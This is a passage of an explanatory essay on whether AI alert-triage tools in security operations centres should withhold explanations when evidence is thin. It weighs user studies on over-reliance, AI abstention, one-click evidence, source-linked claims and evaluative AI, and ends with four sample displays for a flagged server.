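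If the supplier of the new software then announces that it is investigating, the score rises to 70 and the advice appears collapsed, although nobody has learned more about the server. An intruder can also lower the score by deleting logs.

Practitioners recognise the general problem. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that the most skilled groups of attackers use tools nobody has seen before, so a language model has no data to identify them. Another worried that a model that helps rank alerts would favour frequent threats over rare, sophisticated ones. These are opinions, and the interviews did not measure how much evidence new attacks leave.

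The engineer's point also counts against generated explanations. A model without data on the new tool will probably describe a familiar attack that looks similar, and some interviewees said that models "always" hallucinate when an attack is unfamiliar and sophisticated. So the gate may withhold little of value. The greater danger is that a SOC will treat an alert as less urgent because it has no explanation.

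A rule that low coverage never lowers an alert's priority would prevent this. A stricter rule would escalate any alert that lacks a record the system normally produces, such as when a log stops at two in the morning. But many records are missing for ordinary reasons, for example because a customer never deployed the product that produces them. If half the alerts lack a record, escalating all of them leaves the SOC with very little triage.

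### Enough evidence, but no explanation

A gate can also withhold an explanation that the records would have supported. A test of sufficiency checks by Joren and colleagues gives some idea of how often this happens. Of 62 sufficient contexts, the general language model wrongly rejected about 4 and the specialised entailment model about 17. The entailment model also accepted about 3 insufficient contexts, compared with 4 for the general model.

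Using the stricter model would thus lose 13 more sound explanations and stop one more unsound one. If an unsound explanation does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the stricter model is the worse choice here. It becomes the better choice when most cases lack enough evidence. In a SOC where that is true of 900 of 1,000 cases, the same error rates imply that the stricter model would lose about 21 more sound explanations but stop about 17 more unsound ones. At the same ratio, stopping those 17 is worth as much as providing 68 sound explanations.

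A difference between 3 and 4 cases is far too small to base a design on, and these were short factual questions given to models from 2024. A team can measure the rate for its own tool by having experts read a random sample of the cases where the tool gave no explanation.

### A guess can start an inquiry

The gates described so far apply a standard suited to conclusions, but a hypothesis needs less support if someone is going to test it. Suppose an analyst can check in 3 minutes whether an alert comes from the nightly backup, and can skip a 30-minute investigation if it does. Showing "This may be the backup" then saves time on average if the probability that it is right is above 0.1, whereas the cut-off is 0.8 for an explanation that the analyst will take as settled.

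The benefit of showing a guess depends on the analyst checking it. Suppose the guess is right 30% of the time, a right guess saves 30 minutes, and a check takes 3 minutes. Suppose also that one wrong guess in ten hides a real attack, and that missing an attack does as much harm as losing 600 minutes of work. An analyst who checks gains 6 minutes on average (0.3 × 30 − 3), while one who closes the alert without checking loses 33 (0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 600). In this invented case, the guess does more harm than good if analysts skip the check more than about 15% of the time.

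Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) give a reason to worry about that share in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it.

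The last experiment most resembles an explanation panel, because the AI's answer appeared without a request. The share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, it fell from 39% to 7%. At those stakes, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, but people who saw the AI's answers were right 14% of the time.

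In an experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with AI when no money was at stake, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Money made people somewhat more careful. In the next experiment, participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 out of six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it was not.

An analyst who says "I don't know" keeps the alert open, so losing that response would be serious in a SOC. But the AI in these experiments offered answers, not suggestions to test, and Marcoccia and colleagues measured people's answers rather than whether they investigated further. Kim and colleagues found that people wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions after reading an explanation, which raises the same concern but has the same limitation. A lower standard for hypotheses is sound in principle, but the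 tool has to present the guess in a way that makes people check it, and these experiments do not show how.

### Ignored verdicts and private chatbots

Analysts who get no reason may reject a right verdict. In a study by Kim and colleagues, members of the public accepted fewer of the right answers when no explanation came with them. Repeated silence could also make people less willing to follow the tool when it does have something to offer.

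Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each participant chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. For the other group, the AI replied "No advice available." on two of the middle four decisions, after instructions which said that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. In fact, the researchers chose the silent decisions at random. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions, and these are the shares who switched to the AI's recommendation:

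| Participants' view of their own financial skill | Advice every time | Sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Occasional silence from the tool made people who thought they were skilled more receptive. Receptiveness fell among the others, and although that fall could be chance, the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant (p = 0.016). People's actual accuracy before seeing any advice made no detectable difference to how they reacted.

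Occasional silence from the AI seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of its advice. Among confident people whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session with constant advice, but rose from 61% to 67% with occasional silence. Confident people also reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Wolczynski and colleagues say that this lower effort explains the effect on acceptance. But by their own estimate, it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of difference, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

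The experiment also favored silence in one respect, because it compared silence with advice of limited use. On two of the middle decisions, the group with constant advice received a recommendation that often meant swapping one good option for another. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline. Because all the advice was right, any increase in acceptance would look like an improvement. A tool that seems more selective might also make people accept more of its mistakes, which this experiment could not detect.

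Senior analysts who trust their own judgement may tolerate a gate better than its critics expect, while junior analysts may lose help they depend on. All the advice the AI withheld would have been right, but participants never found out. An analyst who learned that a tool had withheld advice on a case it could have solved might be less tolerant.

Analysts who are refused an explanation can also ask a chatbot for one. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees forward data to private email accounts so that they can paste it into ChatGPT. All but one of the 25 interviewees distrusted the companies that provide language models, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud models. These findings don't show that a gate leads people to use chatbots, because the employees may not have had a tool with a gate. But a chatbot would write the withheld explanation without a gate, and the analyst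 might include a customer's logs in the prompt. A team that introduces a gate should therefore track chatbot use before and after, or it may credit the gate with preventing explanations that analysts got from a chatbot.

### Poor evidence that raises the score

When advice appears only above a certain coverage score, analysts have a reason to raise the score with whatever evidence is easiest to find. The message in Stella Ops is to "add one source", and almost any document of the right type counts. At a coverage of 47, a supplier's statement about the wrong version of the library would lift the score to 65 and open the panel. At 25, no single record can raise the score to the 60 needed, so an analyst who spends an hour on the call graph still gets no advice and may look for something quicker next time.

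The same pressure could come from a manager who counts closed cases or a developer who wants a warning to go away. There is no direct evidence here for this argument, which rests on how people tend to treat any score that can keep them from getting something they want.

This objection to gating is also weaker than it first appears, because a purely generative tool would write a fluent paragraph from the wrong supplier's statement too, without requesting more records. The objection applies to a gate that counts documents without reading them. A gate that checks whether the statement covers the installed version would stop this trick, but such checks introduce reading errors.

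### A verdict without its reason

Many gates hide the explanation but still show the verdict, which continues to influence the analyst. Wright reports that in the experiment with proposal evaluators, people who saw only the AI's recommendation also became more likely to follow its guidance. The critic objects that such a gate keeps the pressure to agree but removes the analyst's means of disputing the verdict.

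In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played loan officers in a task that used real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, even though following the recommendation would have maximised profit. They could not have learned of the penalty from the risk prediction alone.

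But some people avoid explanations even when they want the predictions. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment did this, and Chan describes their behaviour as consistent with wilful ignorance. The effect faded when he presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. In one version of the experiment, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people with this bonus were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people whose pay did not favour either side. An analyst whose manager counts closed cases could have a similar motive to avoid an explanation that might reopen one, although Chan did not test this.

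A low rate of opened explanations is poor evidence that the explanations are useless or that little is lost by hiding them. In Chan's second experiment, participants undervalued an explanation even when it would have improved their decision.

Chan's explanations described how the AI had reached its prediction. For the flagged server, the equivalent is "flagged because the version number is on the list". If a fixed rule produced the flag, this explanation needs no runtime data, so a gate that hides it along with the claim about danger withholds a reason the tool could have given with certainty.

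Written reasons can add to the pressure to agree, which is the best reply to the critic. In the latest analysis of the evaluator experiment, recommendations improved decisions when shown alone but not when shown with rationales. It can therefore be better to show a verdict alone than with a persuasive reason.

A stricter gate could hide the verdict as well. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this with wildlife conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). People were significantly more accurate when the system told them it was deferring to them but did not reveal its prediction. This seems to conflict with the missed treatments in the clinicians' experiment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that people in the conservation task saw either all of the AI's predictions or none, whereas the clinicians saw only some of the predictions for a patient. A vulnerability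 scanner often reports many flaws on one server, so hiding the verdict on only one of them would put the analyst in the clinicians' position.

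## What can a tool show between silence and a finished explanation?

A tool that cannot support a full explanation can still show the records behind its verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues measured how people use such records when they can open one with a single click.

### Evidence one click away

The researchers gave 208 members of the public eight claims from fact-checking websites such as Snopes. Each claim came with a language model's verdict (true or false), a certainty score and two closed boxes, each containing a document the model had used. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw nothing more. Another also read an explanation of the verdict. A third read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed to passages in the documents that supported or conflicted with the claim.

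| Explanation shown | People who opened every document | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 |
| Of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 |
| Of the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 |

All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. Those who had prose to read opened fewer documents, a statistically significant difference. But the type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong.

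Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause over-reliance when the evidence is at hand. That may be true, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Explanations of the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points, about as much as explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and a simple calculation puts the true effect between a fall of 4 points and a rise of 12. All three groups also had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

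The task was also unusual because participants chose between using the AI's prediction and an option called "do more research", instead of judging whether a claim was true. In pilot sessions with a true-or-false question, people had concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Participants who chose more research didn't have to do any. An analyst would probably choose it less often, because it would leave them with an open case and less time for the next alert.

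The certainty score had a clearer effect than the prose. People used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when its certainty was below 50%. This compares four claims with four others, so the claims themselves may explain part of the difference.

The score was also confusing. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as was used to build it, the screen showed the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. With only two possible answers, a reader could take that to mean a 69% chance that the claim is true, which is the opposite of the model's verdict. But the researchers had calculated the score from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible verdicts. If a tool displays 1 minus the entropy in bits, for example, it shows 31% certainty for a verdict with a probability of 81.5%.

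The explanation of the uncertainty did not clear this up. One document denied that a professor had said windmills "will 'never generate'" the energy invested in them. The explanation presented those words as support for the claim because they appeared in the denial. One participant described some of these explanations as "very contradictory and confused".

### Why people opened these documents

Most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link, and Warren and colleagues cite a click rate of about 7% in an earlier experiment with medical questions. Several things differed in their own interface:

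- The documents opened in the same window, next to the verdict, while the links led to outside websites.
- The explanations quoted the documents, so a reader knew what to look for.
- The researchers had removed the names of the sources. A link to a well-known website may reassure people without a click, but an anonymous document has to be read.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most. When the names were removed, participants complained that they could not fully trust the evidence, and some treated the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. A security tool should therefore show where a record came from as well as what it contains. The participants were also lay people with only two documents per claim, while an analyst may face thousands of log lines.

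### A source for every statement

Two documents at the bottom of the screen don't show which passage supports each statement in a long explanation. The PaperTrail interface by Martin-Boyle and colleagues shows these links. A language model splits a set of scientific papers into separate claims. When a user asks a question, the model also splits the answer into claims and matches each one to a claim from the papers. The interface also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. In a security tool, that list could show that a paragraph about the flagged server omitted the supplier's statement that its product is not affected.

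The participants worked at NASA and edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but did not make them edit more. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the finished text scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. They also found PaperTrail significantly less usable.

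Participants had only about 20 minutes per draft, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. However, the measure of editing can't distinguish participants who checked the text and found it correct from those who didn't check it. Changing a verdict from "malicious" to "not malicious" also takes much less work than rewriting 300 words, so lower trust might affect an analyst's decisions more than it affects editing.

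A link can also mislead. PaperTrail flags evidence in an answer when its similarity to the papers falls below a threshold, which the researchers set low to avoid too many warnings. But two sentences can be very similar without one entailing the other, as with "The web service loads the library" and "the web service does not load the library." Even when the link is correct, an explanation can cite a real record and misread it, a problem called the grounding illusion.

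### Queries the analyst can rerun

Some records exist only as the result of a search, so the tool can show the search. ntop's *Explainability*, a page of product documentation, describes this for nAnalyst, an assistant for questions about network traffic. A side panel lists every step the assistant took, with the exact database query, the assistant's stated reason for it and the raw result. A "Run query" button reruns the query on the database without the language model. The page also claims that nAnalyst never invents network data, but reports no test of that claim or of any benefit to analysts.

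Rerunning a query can show that the assistant reported a number correctly, but not that the query was the right one. When AIDA missed an attack because it had searched for a single web address, rerunning that search would have returned the same misleading result. The analyst has to read the query and notice that it is too narrow, which takes some skill with databases and more time than rerunning it.

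### Reports written only from structured records

A tool can also keep the prose but restrict what goes into it. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, describe a system that writes incident reports about attacks that unfold in several stages. A separate detection system supplies the likely stage of the attack, the programs and files involved, the important times and the reason for its chosen response. An ordinary program turns these into labelled text fields, and a language model writes a report from the fields alone. Another step splits the report into claims and calculates

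F = number of claims that match the fields / number of claims in the report

If F is below 0.8, the system writes the report again.

The share of unsupported claims fell from 32%, for the same model without these restrictions, to 8%. Without the final check it was 14%, so most of the improvement came from the earlier steps. Fixed templates, in which a program fills in blanks, rarely invented events but often left out important evidence:

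| Type of report | Invented events | Missing important evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Language model without the restrictions | 21.4% | Not given in the text |
| DeepFaith | 6.1% | Not given in the text |

The scores come from automatic matching. Phan and colleagues report that 28% of the templates' claims were unsupported, although the templates copy their content from the fields, so the matching may miss some claims that do have support. No analyst used the reports in the evaluation.

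The threshold also lets errors through. In the published example, a report passed with a score of 0.83, so about one claim in six had no match. F measures grounding in the detection system's output, although the researchers call it "faithfulness". In the same example, the detection system gave a 78% probability that the intruder was moving from one machine to another. A report that names this stage of the attack counts as supported even if the detection system was wrong.

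### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

All of these designs start from a verdict. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which makes no recommendation. The person picks a hypothesis, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that gives each piece of evidence x a weight for a hypothesis h:

weight = log (P(x | h) / P(x | not h))

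The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, negative if it is less likely, and 0 if it is equally likely either way.

A list of weights can be useful because it shows the analyst where evidence conflicts. In the invented example of the flagged server, the call graph and runtime data raised the probability of an exploit from 30% to 90%, and the supplier's "not affected" statement brought it back to 30%. The odds rose from 3/7 to 9 and then fell back to 3/7, so the evidence first multiplied them by 21 and then divided them by 21. The list would show these changes as weights of about +3 and −3.

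The formula can also handle a missing record. If runtime data are missing equally often on exploitable and safe servers, the absence of that data has a weight of 0. Missing logs can, however, be evidence that someone has already broken in, because intruders delete them.

Adding up the weights works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, as Le and colleagues' model assumes, but the server's records are related. If runtime data show a program calling the vulnerable code, the call graph should also show that the code is reachable, so counting both at full weight exaggerates the danger.

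Le and colleagues tested the idea with lay people who judged whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it. Others saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The second group made better decisions and relied less on wrong predictions, though they also relied slightly less on correct ones. They used the evidence more and their own background knowledge less. That works in a test where the answer lies in six facts about a house, but analysts often need their background knowledge to catch errors.

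Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Lay participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Some worked alone and others had a recommendation, evidence, or both. A fifth group had separate buttons for the evidence in favour and the evidence against. This group did not make significantly better decisions, and participants used the evidence only superficially.

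The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Kornowicz's participants had to ask for all of the evidence, while Le and colleagues showed some by default. With only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so a reader can work out what the AI would have recommended. Luck can also affect scores a lot when each person makes only four judgements. Someone who gives the correct answer an 80% probability every time gets an error score of 0.04 (0 is perfect), but giving the wrong answer 80% in one of the four raises it to 0.19.

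Evaluative AI may therefore work better for "what caused this alert?", which could have three or four plausible answers, than for "is it malicious?". Palod and colleagues' weak result in favour of two-sided arguments is compatible with this, but none of these studies tested analysts.

### The analyst's judgement first

A tool can show its full verdict and explanation but make the analyst decide first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several such "cognitive forcing" designs. People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. According to Kornowicz's summary, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not improve people's performance. Le and colleagues add that people trusted the AI less.

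Later studies with radiologists found the opposite risk. Le and colleagues found that radiologists who judged X-ray images first were less likely to take the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. People may defend an answer once they have committed to it.

Suppose that 50 of a tool's 1,000 all-clears are wrong, and that judging first makes analysts reject 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong ones. The analysts would catch 5 more attacks and start 95 more needless investigations. A SOC could accept that for servers that hold customer data but not for a queue of routine spam. Judging first also requires a complete human judgement on every case, which took nearly two minutes per email in Microsoft's phishing trial, but it gives the SOC an opinion that the tool has not influenced.

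### Asking for the missing record

A tool can also ask the analyst for what it lacks, as the Stella Ops message does. There seems to be no published test of this with analysts. The nearest evidence comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested an assistant that asks about a user's preferences before it answers.

In one study, 180 people each had three everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements. The assistant first asked half of them two questions. Each person received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

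| | Correct answers accepted unchanged | Flawed answers accepted unchanged | Time spent reviewing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 81 seconds |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of flawed ones by 13, so people became no better at telling them apart. People also accepted flawed answers more often when the flaw concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%). For instance, the assistant asked whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then suggested one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, although the requirements allowed only one week.

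An analyst who has just supplied a runtime record might similarly assume that the tool has understood it. But Zheng and colleagues' participants supplied preferences, and an analyst who has read the record might be quicker to notice that the tool has misinterpreted it. The safest version of this design probably shows the new record beside the new explanation so the analyst can compare them.

### Four displays for the flagged server

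The table shows four short displays for the flagged server. The reading times are estimates based on the pace of Zheng and colleagues' participants, who reviewed answers of about 200 words in 55–81 seconds. Experienced analysts may be faster, and the estimates don't include time for any checks.

| Display | Text on the screen | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | "The inventory lists a library version with a publicly known flaw. No runtime data are available for this server. No supplier's statement is on file." | 25 | 7–10 seconds |
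| Observation and labelled hypothesis | The same text, then: "Hypothesis, not confirmed: the web service may load this library. To test it, list the libraries that the web service has loaded." | 47 | 13–19 seconds |
| Arguments on both sides | "For danger: the installed version has a publicly known flaw, and attackers can use it to take over a machine that runs the library's code. Against danger: the operating system's supplier may have repaired the flaw without changing the version number, and no record shows any program loading the library." | 50 | 14–20 seconds |
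| Gaps and next checks | "Flagged for its version number. Danger unknown. Missing: proof of a backport (read the package's change log); a supplier's statement (check the supplier's website); runtime data (switch on the sensor for a day)." | 33 | 9–13 seconds |

For a queue of 300 alerts, reading the observations takes about 35–50 minutes, and reading both sides takes about 70–100 minutes. Reading a 200-word explanation of every alert would take 4.5–7 hours, which is most of a shift.

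The observations are the quickest to read and the hardest to dispute, but they leave all the interpretation to the analyst. They don't help an analyst who does not know what a missing runtime record implies. The analyst may also take three calmly worded sentences to mean that nothing is wrong, much as the clinicians seemed to read the AI's deferral as a sign that the patient was healthy.

The labelled hypothesis gives the analyst a test that takes a minute or two, but the test proves less than it appears to. If the web service does not load the library, a hurried analyst may close the case, even though a nightly maintenance job could still load it. Someone could also lose the label by dropping the word "may" when copying the sentence into a case note.

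Showing arguments on both sides could keep the analyst from settling on the first plausible story. But when the file contains little evidence, the tool has to fill both sides with statements that would be true of almost any server. "No record shows any program loading the library" looks like evidence of safety, but here nobody has looked. Two arguments of equal length also make the evidence seem evenly balanced when there is hardly any.

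The list of gaps contains no claim about danger that the records cannot support. Its main drawback is the time the checks take, so their order matters. Reading a change log takes a few minutes and could end the case, while the sensor takes a day. Listing the sensor first could leave a harmless alert open until the next day. The list also contains only the gaps its designer thought of. Programs sometimes carry their own copy of a library, and a sensor that watches only the copy in the inventory would fill the gap in the list but miss the copy in use.
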